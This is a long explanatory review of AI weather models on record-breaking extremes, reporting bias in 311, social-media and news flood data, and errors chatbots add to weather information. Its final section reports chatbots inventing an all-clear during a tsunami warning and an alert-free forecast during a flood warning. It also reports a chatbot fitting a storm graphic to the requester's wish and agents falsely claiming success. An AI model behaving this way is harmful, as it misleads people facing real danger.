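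*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* contrasts Zhang and colleagues' result with an earlier study, from 2024, in which AI models did marginally better than physics-based ones on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events. The two findings are compatible. If 5% of days count as extreme, 37 years contain about 675 of them at each place, so a model has plenty of examples to learn from, whereas it has no local example of an event that breaks the record.

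In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object that Zhang and colleagues compared different kinds of forecast. The atmosphere is chaotic, so today's weather allows several outcomes. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to forecast their average, while HRES calculates one possible outcome. Suppose tomorrow's temperature has an 80% chance of being 37°C and a 20% chance of being 42°C, and the record is 40°C. The average is 38°C. Whenever the temperature breaks the record, a forecast of 38°C is 4°C too low, even though it is the correct average. A forecast that gives a 20% chance of 42°C uses the same information and can still support a warning.

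Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They noted that newer AI models produce ensembles of possible outcomes, but expected these models to have similar trouble with record-breaking events because they learn from the same historical data. According to Physics World, the team is now testing such models.

Wessel and colleagues tested two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records lay above every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded every member of the physics-based ensemble even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier, while the AI ensembles still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one observed.

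These shares count only misses among records that occurred, so a system can lower them by predicting extreme heat too often. When Wessel and colleagues applied a simple statistical correction for the physics-based ensemble's past errors at each location, the ensemble's share of missed records fell to 9–16%, as low as that of the AI systems. But the corrected ensemble then predicted about 40% more records than occurred. The AI systems did better on scores that also count false alarms, and WeatherNext 2 predicted almost the same number of records as occurred. Much of the physics-based ensemble's weakness therefore came from forecasts that were too cool and too similar to one another, which a weather service can partly correct.

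Measurements from 5,778 weather stations gave a smaller difference. At these stations, 62–63% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, and 50–52% were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles. This is probably partly because each forecast value represents a grid cell nearly 30 km across, while a thermometer measures one spot. The records that the AI ensembles missed still matter to a town deciding whether to open cooling centres.

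*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with single forecasts. After the study recalibrated every model with the same statistical method, the AI forecasts held more information about record-breaking events than the physics-based ones. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that the study recalibrated the forecasts on the same data it used to score them. The result therefore shows how much information the forecasts contain, but not how well a weather service could use it in advance.

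### How the reference data change the ranking

To tell whether a forecast missed a record, researchers need to know what the weather was. Stations are too sparse to cover the globe, so most studies use a reconstruction such as ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analysis, which is the estimate of current weather that ECMWF's forecasts start from. The two often disagree about extremes. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

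Van Velthoven and colleagues compared forecasts from four AI ensembles with those from the physics-based ensemble for heat, cold and wind over land in 2022, two to ten days ahead. They measured how far each new extreme exceeded the old record, in units of the normal variation between years. Their main score covers all cases, so it penalises both misses and false alarms.

With ERA5 as the reference, all four AI systems did better on heat records than the physics-based ensemble. Two days ahead, their errors on the main score were 18–34% lower, and for extremes two units beyond the old record they were 55–62% lower. With the operational analysis as the reference, three of the four were generally worse than the physics-based ensemble at the record boundary, but they mostly regained their advantage for extremes further beyond it. The fourth, WeatherNext 2, had received extra training on the operational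 analysis.

The AI systems' large advantage in predicting heat far beyond the old record is based on very few real extremes. Only 28 combinations of grid cell and time exceeded the old heat record by two units, and neighbouring cells may belong to the same heatwave. The AI systems gained mainly by raising fewer false alarms, because the physics-based ensemble predicted heat this extreme about eight times too often compared with ERA5. On the 28 cases that did occur, WeatherNext 2 scored 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble on a measure of the full forecast. Raising fewer false alarms is useful, but it does not help a system warn of the heatwaves that do occur. For cold, all four AI systems also did better on the extremes that occurred.

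Van Velthoven and colleagues then returned to the single forecasts for 2020 and found that the ranking for heat and cold records depended on the reference. The AI models had smaller errors than HRES when the reference was ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when the reference was its own analysis. For wind records, HRES predicted the strength more accurately with either reference. Zhang and colleagues had mostly measured the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own analysis. They had also tested versions of two AI models against the HRES analysis, and HRES did better there too.

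The dispute is therefore narrower than the papers' titles suggest. The evidence for AI is good on the probability of extreme heat but much weaker on the strength of extreme wind. In their review, Messori and colleagues still favour physics-based models for record-breaking events, but they cover only peer-reviewed comparisons. Only a handful of the 73 papers they reviewed deal with such events, and almost all of those tested single forecasts.

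Which forecast is better may also depend on how the cost of protection compares with the loss from a missed event. Messori and colleagues describe a comparison of HRES with ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, on extreme temperature and wind. HRES caught more of the extremes and was more valuable where protection is relatively cheap. AIFS raised fewer false alarms, which made it more valuable where protection is relatively expensive.

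### Better cyclone tracks, but weak winds

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, examined 178 tropical cyclones with hurricane-force winds, from 2021 to 2023 and from 2025. They scored each forecast ensemble by how much probability it placed on the storm's actual position. In 2025, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, did better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare. FGN also located the areas of strongest wind more accurately.

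FGN and the operational version of GenCast, another AI model, still underestimated cyclones' peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. A coastal authority using the AI forecasts could therefore have a better estimate of where a cyclone would land but a worse estimate of how strong its winds would be.

Errors in the training data may explain some of this. ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. The AI models learned first from ERA5 and then from ECMWF's operational analysis, which contains stronger winds, yet their storms stayed close in strength to those in ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues take this as a sign that the earlier training still influences the models, although their comparison cannot prove it. A model can therefore underestimate severe storms even when its training data include them, if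 the data show them as too weak.

The forecast storms preserved an important physical relationship found in real cyclones, where stronger winds go with lower pressure. The rank correlation between the two was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the operational analysis. This does not show that the models would handle a storm more extreme than any in their training data, because the test storms were not chosen on that basis. The study also started from storms known to have occurred, so it could not count false alarms about cyclones that never formed.

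### Unprecedented in one place, familiar in another

Weather that breaks a record in one place may be ordinary in another place or season. March heat that breaks a record in a northern city, for example, may be normal there in May, or in March a thousand kilometres to the south. A global AI model is trained on all these places and seasons, so its training data may include very similar conditions. The heat is still unprecedented by the definition Zhang and colleagues use.

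Data from other places can make up for a short record. A 37-year record from one region has a 69% chance of containing no once-in-100-years event. If 50 regions had similar but independent weather, their combined records would cover 1,850 region-years and contain about 18 such events.

The rainfall that flooded Dubai in 2024 may be an example. According to Messori and colleagues, a later study by Sun's team found that GraphCast and AIFS predicted it up to eight days ahead, although it was roughly twice the largest amount in the training data for the region. The team attributes this to similar rainstorms elsewhere in the data and calls such transfer "translocation". Extrapolation, by contrast, means going beyond everything the model has seen anywhere. FourCastNet partly succeeded at translocation when storms from one ocean basin were removed from its training data, but failed at extrapolation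 when storms from all basins were removed.

A model that applies what it learned from other events can still underestimate an event's strength. In July 2021, rain in Henan, China, broke the national record for hourly rainfall. Messori and colleagues report that GraphCast predicted the location of the rain more accurately than HRES but underestimated the total, even in forecasts that began as the event started.

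Whether an event is out-of-distribution therefore depends on the whole weather situation. An event that sets a local record can resemble events elsewhere in a global model's training data. The noTC experiment shows the reverse case, where the training data included many pressures below 988 hPa but none in a tropical cyclone. Sun and colleagues suggest looking for dynamically similar events anywhere in the training data before calling an event unseen. Counting local records cannot separate events that have such matches from those that don't, and none of the studies of records sorts its cases this way.

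The new results therefore do not refute the removal experiment's finding. Wessel and colleagues show that AI ensembles can give useful probabilities for heat beyond the local record, but many of those records may have had counterparts elsewhere. They say their results do not rule out limits to extrapolation, and they recommend removal experiments to test for such limits. Their objection to Zhang and colleagues also does not apply to Sun and colleagues' result. The Full and noTC versions were the same kind of model, trained the same way, so a tendency to forecast an average cannot explain why only one of them missed the strong storms.

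The most direct test would be to repeat the removal experiment with an AI ensemble such as FGN. If no member predicted a storm much stronger than the strongest in the training data, the limit would apply to the newer systems too. If some did, probabilistic training would have solved at least part of the problem. Until that test is done, the greatest doubt is about events with no counterpart anywhere, such as new extremes in the hottest places on Earth.

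### Generating extremes that nobody has recorded

Developers can give rare examples more weight during training, but this only helps with events that appear in the data. If an event never appears, someone has to create examples of it.

In 2025, Sun and colleagues knew of no generative AI model that had produced physically realistic extremes beyond its training data, although such models could generate artificial examples with little computing power. Training these models repeatedly on their own output can also make them worse. Sun and colleagues consider physical models or theory a more promising way to create strong storms. It is then difficult to place an artificial cyclone in a realistic global weather map without causing impossible winds or pressures around it.

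Zhang and colleagues propose training models on simulations of other climates or on simulations produced by "ensemble boosting". In this method, researchers restart a physics-based simulation shortly before an extreme event, with slightly changed conditions, to see how much worse the event could have become. In support, they cite the finding that FourCastNet predicts strong cyclones much better when its training data include them. Those cyclones were real storms in ERA5, so the finding doesn't show whether simulated ones would work as well.

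Physical constraints are another possible remedy, but the FourCastNet experiment gives reasons for caution. Away from the surface, the winds around a cyclone should roughly satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

The left side is the inward force due to pressure, where g is gravity and Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure at distance r from the centre. The right side contains the centrifugal and Coriolis terms, where V is the wind speed and f depends on latitude. Within about 200 km of the centre, forecasts from both the Full and noTC versions violated this balance. Since the Full versions still predicted the strong storms fairly well, the violation was probably not the main reason the noTC versions failed, and enforcing the balance might not fix them.

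Rare-event sampling lets physics-based models simulate extreme events with less computation. Suppose a storm must pass three stages to become extreme, and only a tenth of the simulations that reach each stage pass it, so that one in 1,000 produces an extreme storm. Collecting 100 such storms with ordinary simulations would take about 100,000 runs. A researcher could instead start 100 simulations, keep the ten or so that pass the first stage, make ten slightly altered copies of each, and repeat this at the next two stages. This yields about 100 extreme storms from a few hundred partial runs. Multiplying the shares that passed each stage gives the storm's probability, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

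The difficult step is identifying early which simulations are likely to produce an extreme event. Sun and colleagues suggest that fast AI forecasts could be used for this, while a physics-based model simulates the storm itself. Developers could then add the resulting storms to an AI model's training data. Sampling of this kind has already produced rare extremes in physics-based models, including some gray swans, but the full cycle, from AI-guided sampling to better AI forecasts, was still a proposal.

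Planners who design dams or sea walls need estimates of how often an extreme will occur over centuries. AI climate emulators, which imitate a climate model with much less computing, can generate thousands of years of artificial weather. But if an emulator cannot produce storms stronger than those in its training data, a longer run adds little information about such storms. The estimates would look precise because they draw on so many simulated years, even though their accuracy would still depend on a few decades of real data.

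Messori and colleagues describe a very large AI ensemble that was tested on actual weather. It reproduced ECMWF's index of extreme weather with similar reliability, although its overall forecasts lagged 12 to 18 hours behind those of the physics-based ensemble. Matching an established warning tool does not show that the ensemble's most extreme members are realistic.

Sun and colleagues propose two stricter tests. In the first, researchers withhold strong events from training, as Sun and colleagues did, and check whether the model can produce them. In the second, they simulate hundreds of years with a physics-based climate model, train the emulator on a short part of the simulation, and compare how often extremes occur in the emulator's output and in the full simulation. They would also have to check that the generated storms obey the laws of physics. The second test doesn't require centuries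 of observations, but it measures the emulator only against the climate model, which may itself be inaccurate for the rarest storms. Messori and colleagues list several ways to improve forecasts of events outside the historical data, including training on simulations of warmer climates, but these methods remain largely untested.

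## Whose experience do the sources leave out?

Some extreme events are missing from the data because they have not happened yet. Many ordinary floods are missing because nobody called the city, posted a photo or wrote an article about them. These gaps are rarely spread evenly. If people in one place report most of their floods and people in another report few, a model can rate the first place as more dangerous even when it isn't.

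Suppose two districts each suffer 100 floods. Residents of the first report 90 of them, and residents of the second report 30. A model trained on the reports ranks the first district as three times as dangerous, although both face the same danger. In general,

reports = floods × reporting rate

so 30 reports could mean 100 floods at a reporting rate of 30%, or 30 floods at a rate of 100%.

More data of the same kind only makes the analyst more confident in the wrong ratio. After ten times as many floods, the districts have sent in 900 and 300 reports, and the ratio is still three. If reports arrive independently, the 95% interval for the ratio narrows from about 2.0–4.5 to about 2.6–3.4, but the true ratio is 1.

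### Calls to the city

New Yorkers use 311 to report flooded streets and other non-emergency problems to the city. In *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2023) used these reports to estimate which areas flooded after Hurricane Ida in 2021. They divided the city into 2,221 census tracts, which typically have a few thousand residents each. About four hours after the storm began, people had reported floods in 8% of them. The other tracts may have been dry, or may have had floods that nobody reported.

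How much an analyst can conclude from silence depends on the reporting rate. Let p be the probability that a tract flooded, judged from its surroundings, and ψ the probability that residents report a flood if there is one. If nobody reports a flood that didn't happen, which the study assumes, the probability of a flood in a silent tract is

p(1 − ψ) / [p(1 − ψ) + (1 − p)]

Suppose there is a 50% chance that an area has flooded. If no one reports a flood, that probability falls to about 9% where residents report 90% of floods, but only to about 47% where they report 10%.

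The team could not estimate p or ψ from the reports alone, so it assumed that neighbouring tracts tend to flood together. Under this assumption, a tract with no reports has probably flooded if the tracts around it have reports. The team also let ψ vary with income, race, home ownership and other features of each tract. Using combined data from Ida and two other storms, it estimated reporting rates from about 0.1 to 0.9. The average rate for white residents was 24% higher than for Black residents and 18% higher than for Hispanic residents. These averages describe the neighbourhoods where people live, since the model does not use callers' identities.

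Nobody had a full list of the real floods, so the team tested whether the first hours of reports predicted which tracts would report later that week. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking, their model scored 0.68, compared with 0.63 and 0.65 for two simpler methods. But a version that gave every tract the same reporting rate also scored 0.68. Later reports have the same bias as earlier ones, so this test cannot show whether the correction for race and income is right. In simulations, where the team knew where the floods were, letting reporting rates differ between tracts raised the score from 0.52 to 0.64. However, the team had generated those floods and reports under the model's own assumptions.

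Duplicate reports offer a way to estimate the reporting rate without relying on neighbours. Once someone has reported a fallen tree, the tree is known to exist, and the speed at which other people report it indicates how readily residents report. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) applies this idea to New York. As a simple illustration, suppose reports of a problem arrive at random at a rate of λ per day and the problem lasts T days. The share of such problems that get at least one report is

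1 − e^(−λT)

The chance that at least one report arrives during a ten-day problem is 86% where reports arrive every five days on average, and 39% where they arrive every 20 days.

One persistent caller could look like several residents, so the researchers removed duplicates with the same phone number, email address or full name. They also had to discard every report that didn't lead to an inspection, because the city's parks department linked duplicates only for inspected incidents. If inspectors favour problems with many reports, the estimated rates are too high.

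### Posts from a flooded city

Social media posts arrive faster than most official data, and language models can now read thousands of them. *CrisiSense-RAG* (Xiao, Yin and Mostafavi, 2026) tested such a system on Hurricane Harvey, which flooded the Houston area in 2017. The system uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection for relevant documents and a language model bases its answer on them. The collection held 458,453 tweets, 26,107 calls to 311, rain gauge data, records of past losses and aerial photos. Four language models estimated what share of each ZIP code, or US postal area, had flooded. In the 110 areas with aerial photos, the models' average errors ranged from 8.9 to 19.6 percentage points.

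The photos dated from 31 August, when most of the water had receded. The system therefore gives text more weight than photos, and ignores photos that seem to contradict reports of flooding. This prevents a late photo of a dry street from overriding a true report, but it also limits how far photos can correct one-sided text.

Xiao and colleagues describe two large errors in detail:

| ZIP code | Actually flooded | Estimate | Main evidence in the tweets |
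|---|---|---|---|
| 77026 | 72.3% | 35% | closed highways |
| 77056 | 37.7% | 70% | streets like rivers, a bayou far over its banks |

The system estimated that 77056 had twice as much flooding as 77026, when almost the reverse was true. The search returned 20 tweets and 20 calls for each area, so a lack of posts did not cause the error. In 77026, people reported flooded roads, and the model underestimated how far the water had spread into the neighbourhoods behind them. In 77056, vivid posts about a few places led the model to overestimate flooding in a largely commercial district on higher ground. Photo analysis failed in both areas, so the estimates relied on text. Xiao and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate typical errors, and they don't show how often such errors occur.

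In places with hardly any posts or calls, the system could estimate almost no flooding even when the area had flooded. For the language model with the lowest error, underestimates clustered at the outer edge of the flood zone, where tweets were sparse. Tweets are also hard to place on a map, because fewer than 1% carry coordinates. The system searches for street and neighbourhood names instead, but 40% of the tweets it retrieved contained no explicit place name.

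### The same house from a drone and a satellite

Cameras can record damage that nobody reports, but the type of image affects how much damage people see. Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Now you see it, Now you don't*, compared damage labels for 15,814 buildings that both drones and satellites photographed after Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey. About 90% of the buildings were in the area hit by Ian. People labelled both sets of images on the same scale: no damage, minor damage, major damage or destroyed, plus a category for sites without a recognisable building.

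The drone and satellite labels differed for 29% to 36% of the buildings, depending on which satellite image was used for the many buildings that had several. The low figure comes from choosing an image that matched the drone label whenever there was one, and the high figure comes from choosing a mismatch whenever possible. Using the satellite image taken closest in time to the drone flight gives 32%.

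Only 7.4% of pairs of satellite images of the same building had different labels, which suggests that careless labelling does not explain the gap. But that figure may understate the inconsistency, because reviewers looked at all the satellite images of a building together before settling the labels.

The satellite labels generally showed less damage than the drone labels. Of the buildings with major damage according to the drone images, about 2.4 times as many had a satellite label of "no damage" or "minor damage" as had one of "major damage". If the drone labels are right, people using satellite images recognised at most 30% of major damage. The two sources had similar numbers of destroyed buildings. In effect, people using satellite images identified most collapsed houses but usually underestimated the damage to houses that were still standing with part of a wall or roof gone.

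A damage model could reproduce every satellite label in its test data and still disagree with the drone labels for 29% of buildings. Drone images are sharper, at 2–5 cm per pixel compared with 30–80 cm for satellites, but this does not prove that their labels are right. Manzini and colleagues had no ground inspections to check the labels against, and floodwater can ruin the inside of a house without leaving a mark visible from above. They also cite a case after Hurricane Laura in which mistakes in labelling drone images led to the demolition of repairable houses.

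### From news articles to data

News reports cover events that cameras and emergency lines don't record, such as closed schools or lost work. Suppose an article says that a flood left hundreds homeless in one town and destroyed a bridge in another. A language model that extracts these impacts must confirm and date the flood, assign the homeless people and the bridge to the right towns, and turn "hundreds" into a number or a range. The system must also identify other articles about the same flood, or it will count the damage twice. An error at any of these steps enters the data set.

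*Assessing socio-economic climate impacts from text data* (Madruga de Brito, Madureira and colleagues, 2026) reviews 64 studies that used text to examine the impacts of hazards such as floods, storms and droughts. Social media was a source in 45 studies and news articles in 13. Only seven used large language models, so there is still little evidence on these models. Only four studies extracted figures such as deaths or losses. Most counted how often texts mentioned an impact, which reflects media attention as well as severity.

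Madruga de Brito and colleagues cite a finding that a disaster in Africa must kill 45 times as many people as one in Europe to receive coverage in Western media. News coverage also favours cities over rural areas, and storms and floods over droughts. Social media overrepresent younger people and city dwellers. Digital archives have grown over time, which can create an upward trend in recorded disasters even if the actual number stays the same.

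Google's Groundsource, the flood data that Gemini extracted from news reports, is a current example. The manual check that found 82% of entries usable covered 400 randomly selected entries, according to the third-party page *google groundsource explorer*, so the margin of error is about four percentage points. But checking entries cannot reveal floods that are missing from the data.

Zlydenko and colleagues checked Groundsource for missing floods by comparing it with the Global Disaster Alert and Coordination System (GDACS), which the United Nations and the European Commission run. Groundsource contained between 85% and 100% of the severe floods that GDACS recorded from 2020 to 2026. This is good coverage of major disasters, but journalists are most likely to report severe floods, so the comparison is much weaker evidence about small floods in places with few journalists.

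*Dissecting Groundsource*, an individual's unreviewed analysis, finds that Africa accounts for 4.2% of the recorded floods but about 17% of the world's population. Population is only a rough guide to how many floods a continent has. Still, one would expect a gap this large if the news reports covered African floods less often than floods elsewhere.

### What an analyst can correct

An analyst who knows the reporting rates can correct for them by dividing each district's reports by its rate, which gives 90 / 0.9 = 100 floods in the first district and 30 / 0.3 = 100 floods in the second. But if the rate is wrong, the estimate will be too. If the analyst puts the second district's rate at 20% instead of 30%, its estimate rises to 150 floods, and it looks more dangerous than the first.

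Very low reporting rates make the correction unstable. Suppose a third district also has 100 floods but reports only three. Dividing by 0.03 gives the right answer, but one more report would raise the estimate by 33 floods. If the district never reports a flood, the estimate is zero whatever positive rate the analyst divides by. Information about neighbouring tracts can help when a single tract reports nothing, but it is much less useful when no tract in the region reports.

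News data have the same limit. Dividing flood mentions by total articles can correct for a growing archive, but it cannot reveal floods in a town that no newspaper covers.

An independent source can provide the missing information. In *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) combined 9.6 million 311 reports from New York with 1.04 million city inspections from 2021 to 2023. They excluded inspections that residents' reports had triggered, because these would have reproduced the reporting bias. The city's rat inspection data did not give the reason for each visit, so the team kept only visits that seemed to belong to scheduled rounds, when inspectors checked many buildings in the same tract in one week.

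The model learns each neighbourhood's condition from the inspections and estimates how likely residents are to report a problem, given that condition and the neighbourhood's demographics. Its predictions correlated 5.3 times as strongly with real inspection ratings as those of a model trained only on reports. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the reports-only model's correlation was at most about 0.19, so reports alone are a poor guide to these conditions. When conditions were equally bad, neighbourhoods with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents reported more problems.

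This approach requires inspecting places where nobody requested an inspection. New York did this for only five of the 139 types of problem in the data, so the team could not compare the model's estimates with inspections for the other 134. A second source also has to be independent of the first in practice. Adding news reports to tweets would add little information about a rural area that appears in neither. Madruga de Brito and colleagues recommend comparing text data with established databases, but they warn against treating EM-DAT as the truth. That database also relies on official and media reports.

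### Is a biased source better than none?

Inspections may take days in an emergency, so a biased source that is available within hours may be better than none. Xiao and colleagues' experiment offers a test of this, because they also ran their system without tweets, keeping the 311 calls, rain gauges, past losses and photos. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, in the estimated share of each area that flooded.

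| Language model | With tweets | Without tweets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 8.9 | 14.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1 | 17.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 17.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 19.6 | 27.1 |

Tweets reduced the error for all four models, by 4.4 to 7.5 points, so the biased source was worth using for this purpose and this storm. Tweets were less useful for estimating damage to buildings. Only Qwen 3.5 did better with them, while Gemini 3 Flash did about the same and the other two models did worse. The errors are averages over 110 areas, so estimates could have become worse in places where few people posted, even when the average improved.

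Whether a biased source helps also depends on the decision. Suppose a city has 120 repair crews to divide between the two districts in the invented example. With no reports, it might send 60 to each, which is the right division because both had the same number of floods. If it follows the reports, it makes a worse decision, sending 90 to the first and 30 to the second. But each true report helps a crew decide which street to drain tonight, even though residents of the second district will get less help from the system.

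Agostini and colleagues examined a similar choice for New York after Ida. They supposed that the city could inspect 100 tracts that had sent no report, and chose those with the highest estimated probability of flooding. When they assumed equal reporting rates everywhere, non-white residents and people without a high school degree were underrepresented in the chosen tracts. Allowing the rates to differ reduced this gap. That is fairer if the flooding affected all groups equally, but a storm may hit some neighbourhoods harder than others. Without a record of the actual floods, the team could not check whether the chosen tracts had flooded.

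## What new errors do chatbots bring?

Chatbots inherit gaps in their sources, such as a flood that was left out. They also add errors of their own because a language model turns whatever it receives into fluent text, and a wrong sentence can read as smoothly as a correct one. The model can fill a gap with plausible but invented details, repeat information that has expired, blend good and bad sources so that readers can't tell where a claim came from, or emphasize whatever the user's request implied.

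### Inventing what is missing

A language model writes by repeatedly adding a likely next piece of text. After the words "The county cancelled the warning at", a time of day is a likely continuation, even if the county never cancelled it. Ordinary sentences rarely leave blanks for missing information, as tables can, so the model tends to supply a detail.

Image generators make similar errors on maps. The US National Weather Service's office in Missoula posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho, that gave "Orangeotild" a 10% chance of high winds and showed "Whata Bod" missing the stronger gusts. Neither town exists, Mellen reported in *‘Whata Bod’*. The agency said the office had used AI to make the base map under the forecast. The wind figures may have been right, but residents could not tell which places they applied to. The odd names made the error easier to spot than a real town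 in the wrong place would have been.

Invented reassurance is more dangerous. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) describes a test of a weather assistant in Tucson, Arizona, during a flash flood warning. One version of the assistant had access only to the season and the current weather, with no information about alerts. It stated that there were no active alerts, when the National Weather Service had issued two.

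### Repeating what has expired

A correct warning can be out of date within an hour. A language model's training data end at some point, so a chatbot has to search for newer facts, and the search may also return old pages. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact gives an example from politics. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, corrected a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani after Full Fact had published a correction. But the new answer claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York, which had been true until he took office.

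Official practice can make this worse. According to *Are we safe yet*, authorities rarely send a message when a danger has passed, and when they do, they often say only that the alert has expired or been cancelled. The warning may therefore be the last official text that a search finds.

Announcing too early that a danger has ended is worse than announcing it late. On 29 July 2025, an earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula sent a tsunami across the Pacific. The Hawaii timeline below comes from the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center's bulletins (2025), except for the last entry, which comes from County of Kaua‘i's *Tsunami Advisory cancelled for the State of Hawai'i*.

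| Hawaii time | Official status |
|---|---|
| 1:25 pm | Earthquake |
| 1:33 pm | Tsunami watch |
| 2:43 pm | Tsunami warning, with the first wave expected at 7:17 pm |
| 3:51 pm | Warning continues |
| 8:00 pm | Warning continues, waves reaching the islands |
| 10:38 pm | Warning reduced to an advisory |
| 9:00 am, 30 July | Advisory cancelled |

Grok repeatedly and wrongly told users that the center had cancelled the tsunami warning. The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025) quotes a post saying that the warning was cancelled at 3:23 pm "after data showed no significant waves" and that Hawaii was safe. The center issued no bulletin at 3:23 pm, and the first wave was still almost four hours away. The sea later rose 1.74 metres above its normal level at Kahului on Maui. Four minutes after the false claim, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations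 were under way.

Grok may have drawn on a notice about an earlier tsunami, or it may have made up a typical cancellation. The posts alone don't show which. Its answers contradicted each other, so one correct reply doesn't guarantee that the next user will get the same.

Users also reported that AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results, gave wrong answers about the warnings. The Star does not quote those answers, so readers cannot check them against the timeline. Google replied that Search updates automatically and was now showing a dedicated tsunami alert. The danger passed without major damage.

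### Blending good and bad sources

Many chatbots apply retrieval-augmented generation to the whole web. One answer can combine an official bulletin, an old news story and a joke from social media, all in the same confident tone. Links help only if the reader opens them. When Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities, one Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports, but then claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs. Its links led to fake news articles.

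Reliable sources can also mislead if the model receives only part of a record. The National Weather Service sometimes broadcasts test warnings nationwide, marked as tests in a status field. All ten tsunami cases in Fadurudeen's first data set turned out to be tests. The assistant's software didn't check the status field, so it could have presented a test as a real warning. Fadurudeen found the mistake only because the model identified one of the alerts as a test.

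Databases have similar traps. Xiao, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *DisasterLex*, worked with a database of hazards, population and infrastructure in Texas that uses codes such as −999 for missing values. Suppose 9,999 areas have a vulnerability score of 0.5 and one has no score. If a chatbot's query treats the code as a number, the average is

(9,999 × 0.5 − 999) / 10,000 ≈ 0.40

An average of 0.40 looks reasonable, so a reader has no reason to suspect that one missing value lowered it by a fifth. Tables can also use opposite scales, so that a high score means more resilient in one and more vulnerable in another. A summary that combines them can rank the safest places as the most exposed.

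### Stressing what the request implied

*Alabama emergency manager urges residents not to use social media for updates* (Duggins, 2026) reports that on 8 October 2026, as Hurricane Isaias approached the Gulf Coast, the emergency manager of Mobile County, Alabama, urged residents to get their updates from a trusted source such as the National Weather Service. Many people would also trust a county emergency manager, but the US news site Grist reports that one on the Alabama coast published an inaccurate graphic he had made with a chatbot. The graphic showed where Isaias might bring a "sting jet", a term meteorologists normally use for a narrow stream of descending wind in certain storms outside the tropics.

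The official wanted people to focus on the risk in his county. "It did what he wanted it to do," said Laura Myers, a disaster researcher at the University of Alabama, but the result was not meteorologically accurate. Developers train chatbots to follow instructions, and users often prefer answers that fit their expectations. If someone asks for a graphic that stresses the wind, a chatbot is more likely to produce a dramatic one than to reply that the forecast doesn't support it.

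The account is second-hand, because Myers heard about the graphic from a meteorologist, and Grist doesn't report whether anyone acted on it. But people can act on a wrong map when its source seems reliable. Grist's *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation* cites a government study of a 2017 flood in California, during which an inaccurate map on Twitter caused an unnecessary mass evacuation.

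### How often are chatbots wrong?

*Google AI's Hiking Advice Fails, Stranding Hikers on Remote Mountain* (IBTimes UK, September 2026) described the rescue of three hikers on Mount Shasta in California who had relied on Gemini to plan their trip. Newspapers don't report the trips that go well, so such stories are weak evidence of how often chatbots are wrong. Measuring that requires a fixed set of questions with known answers.

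Fadurudeen recorded real US weather alerts over four days in October 2026 and replayed them to one model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The main comparison used 69 cases with an active alert and 32 without one. Fadurudeen labelled every response to the alert cases by hand, counting it as false reassurance if it claimed there was no alert or no danger.

| What the model received | False reassurance during an alert | Some alarm in quiet cases |
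|---|---|---|
| Alerts and the assistant's full instructions | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 |
| Alerts and neutral instructions | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 |
| No alerts, neutral instructions | 26 of 69 (38%) | 31 of 32 |
| No alerts, and an instruction to say so | 31 of 69 (45%) | 32 of 32 |

Without alerts, the model gave false reassurance in more than a third of the cases, usually by describing calm conditions. It also rated almost every quiet case as at least a minor danger, so its answers did little to distinguish dangerous days from quiet ones. With the alerts, it gave no false reassurance.

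Telling the model to disclose that it couldn't see live alerts did not help. The model disclosed this in only 12 of 69 responses, and false reassurances rose from 26 to 31, a change that could easily be chance. Fadurudeen contrasts this with an earlier test of AI agents whose tools failed, in which an instruction to be open about failures cut false claims of success from 22.8% to 9.3%. Those agents had to report failures of tools they had tried to use, whereas the model in the weather test received no signal that anything was missing.

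Live data did not prevent false alarms. When given live alerts and neutral instructions, the model raised some alarm in 28 quiet cases, although only one was rated "moderate" or higher. Adding a sentence that told the model to say plainly when there were no alerts and not to invent urgency reduced the number to 10. Part of the problem may be that asking for advice on preparing for bad weather implies there is something to prepare for.

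The 38% is a rough figure for one model in one week of autumn. Fadurudeen built the assistant, labeled the responses alone, and revised the categories after a first pass found six false reassurances from the full version. The computer that recorded the alerts was asleep 77% of the time and probably missed many short warnings, such as those for tornadoes. Four requests to the full version also failed, probably because the answers hit a length limit, and users would have received no guidance. Three of the four were in cases with an active alert.

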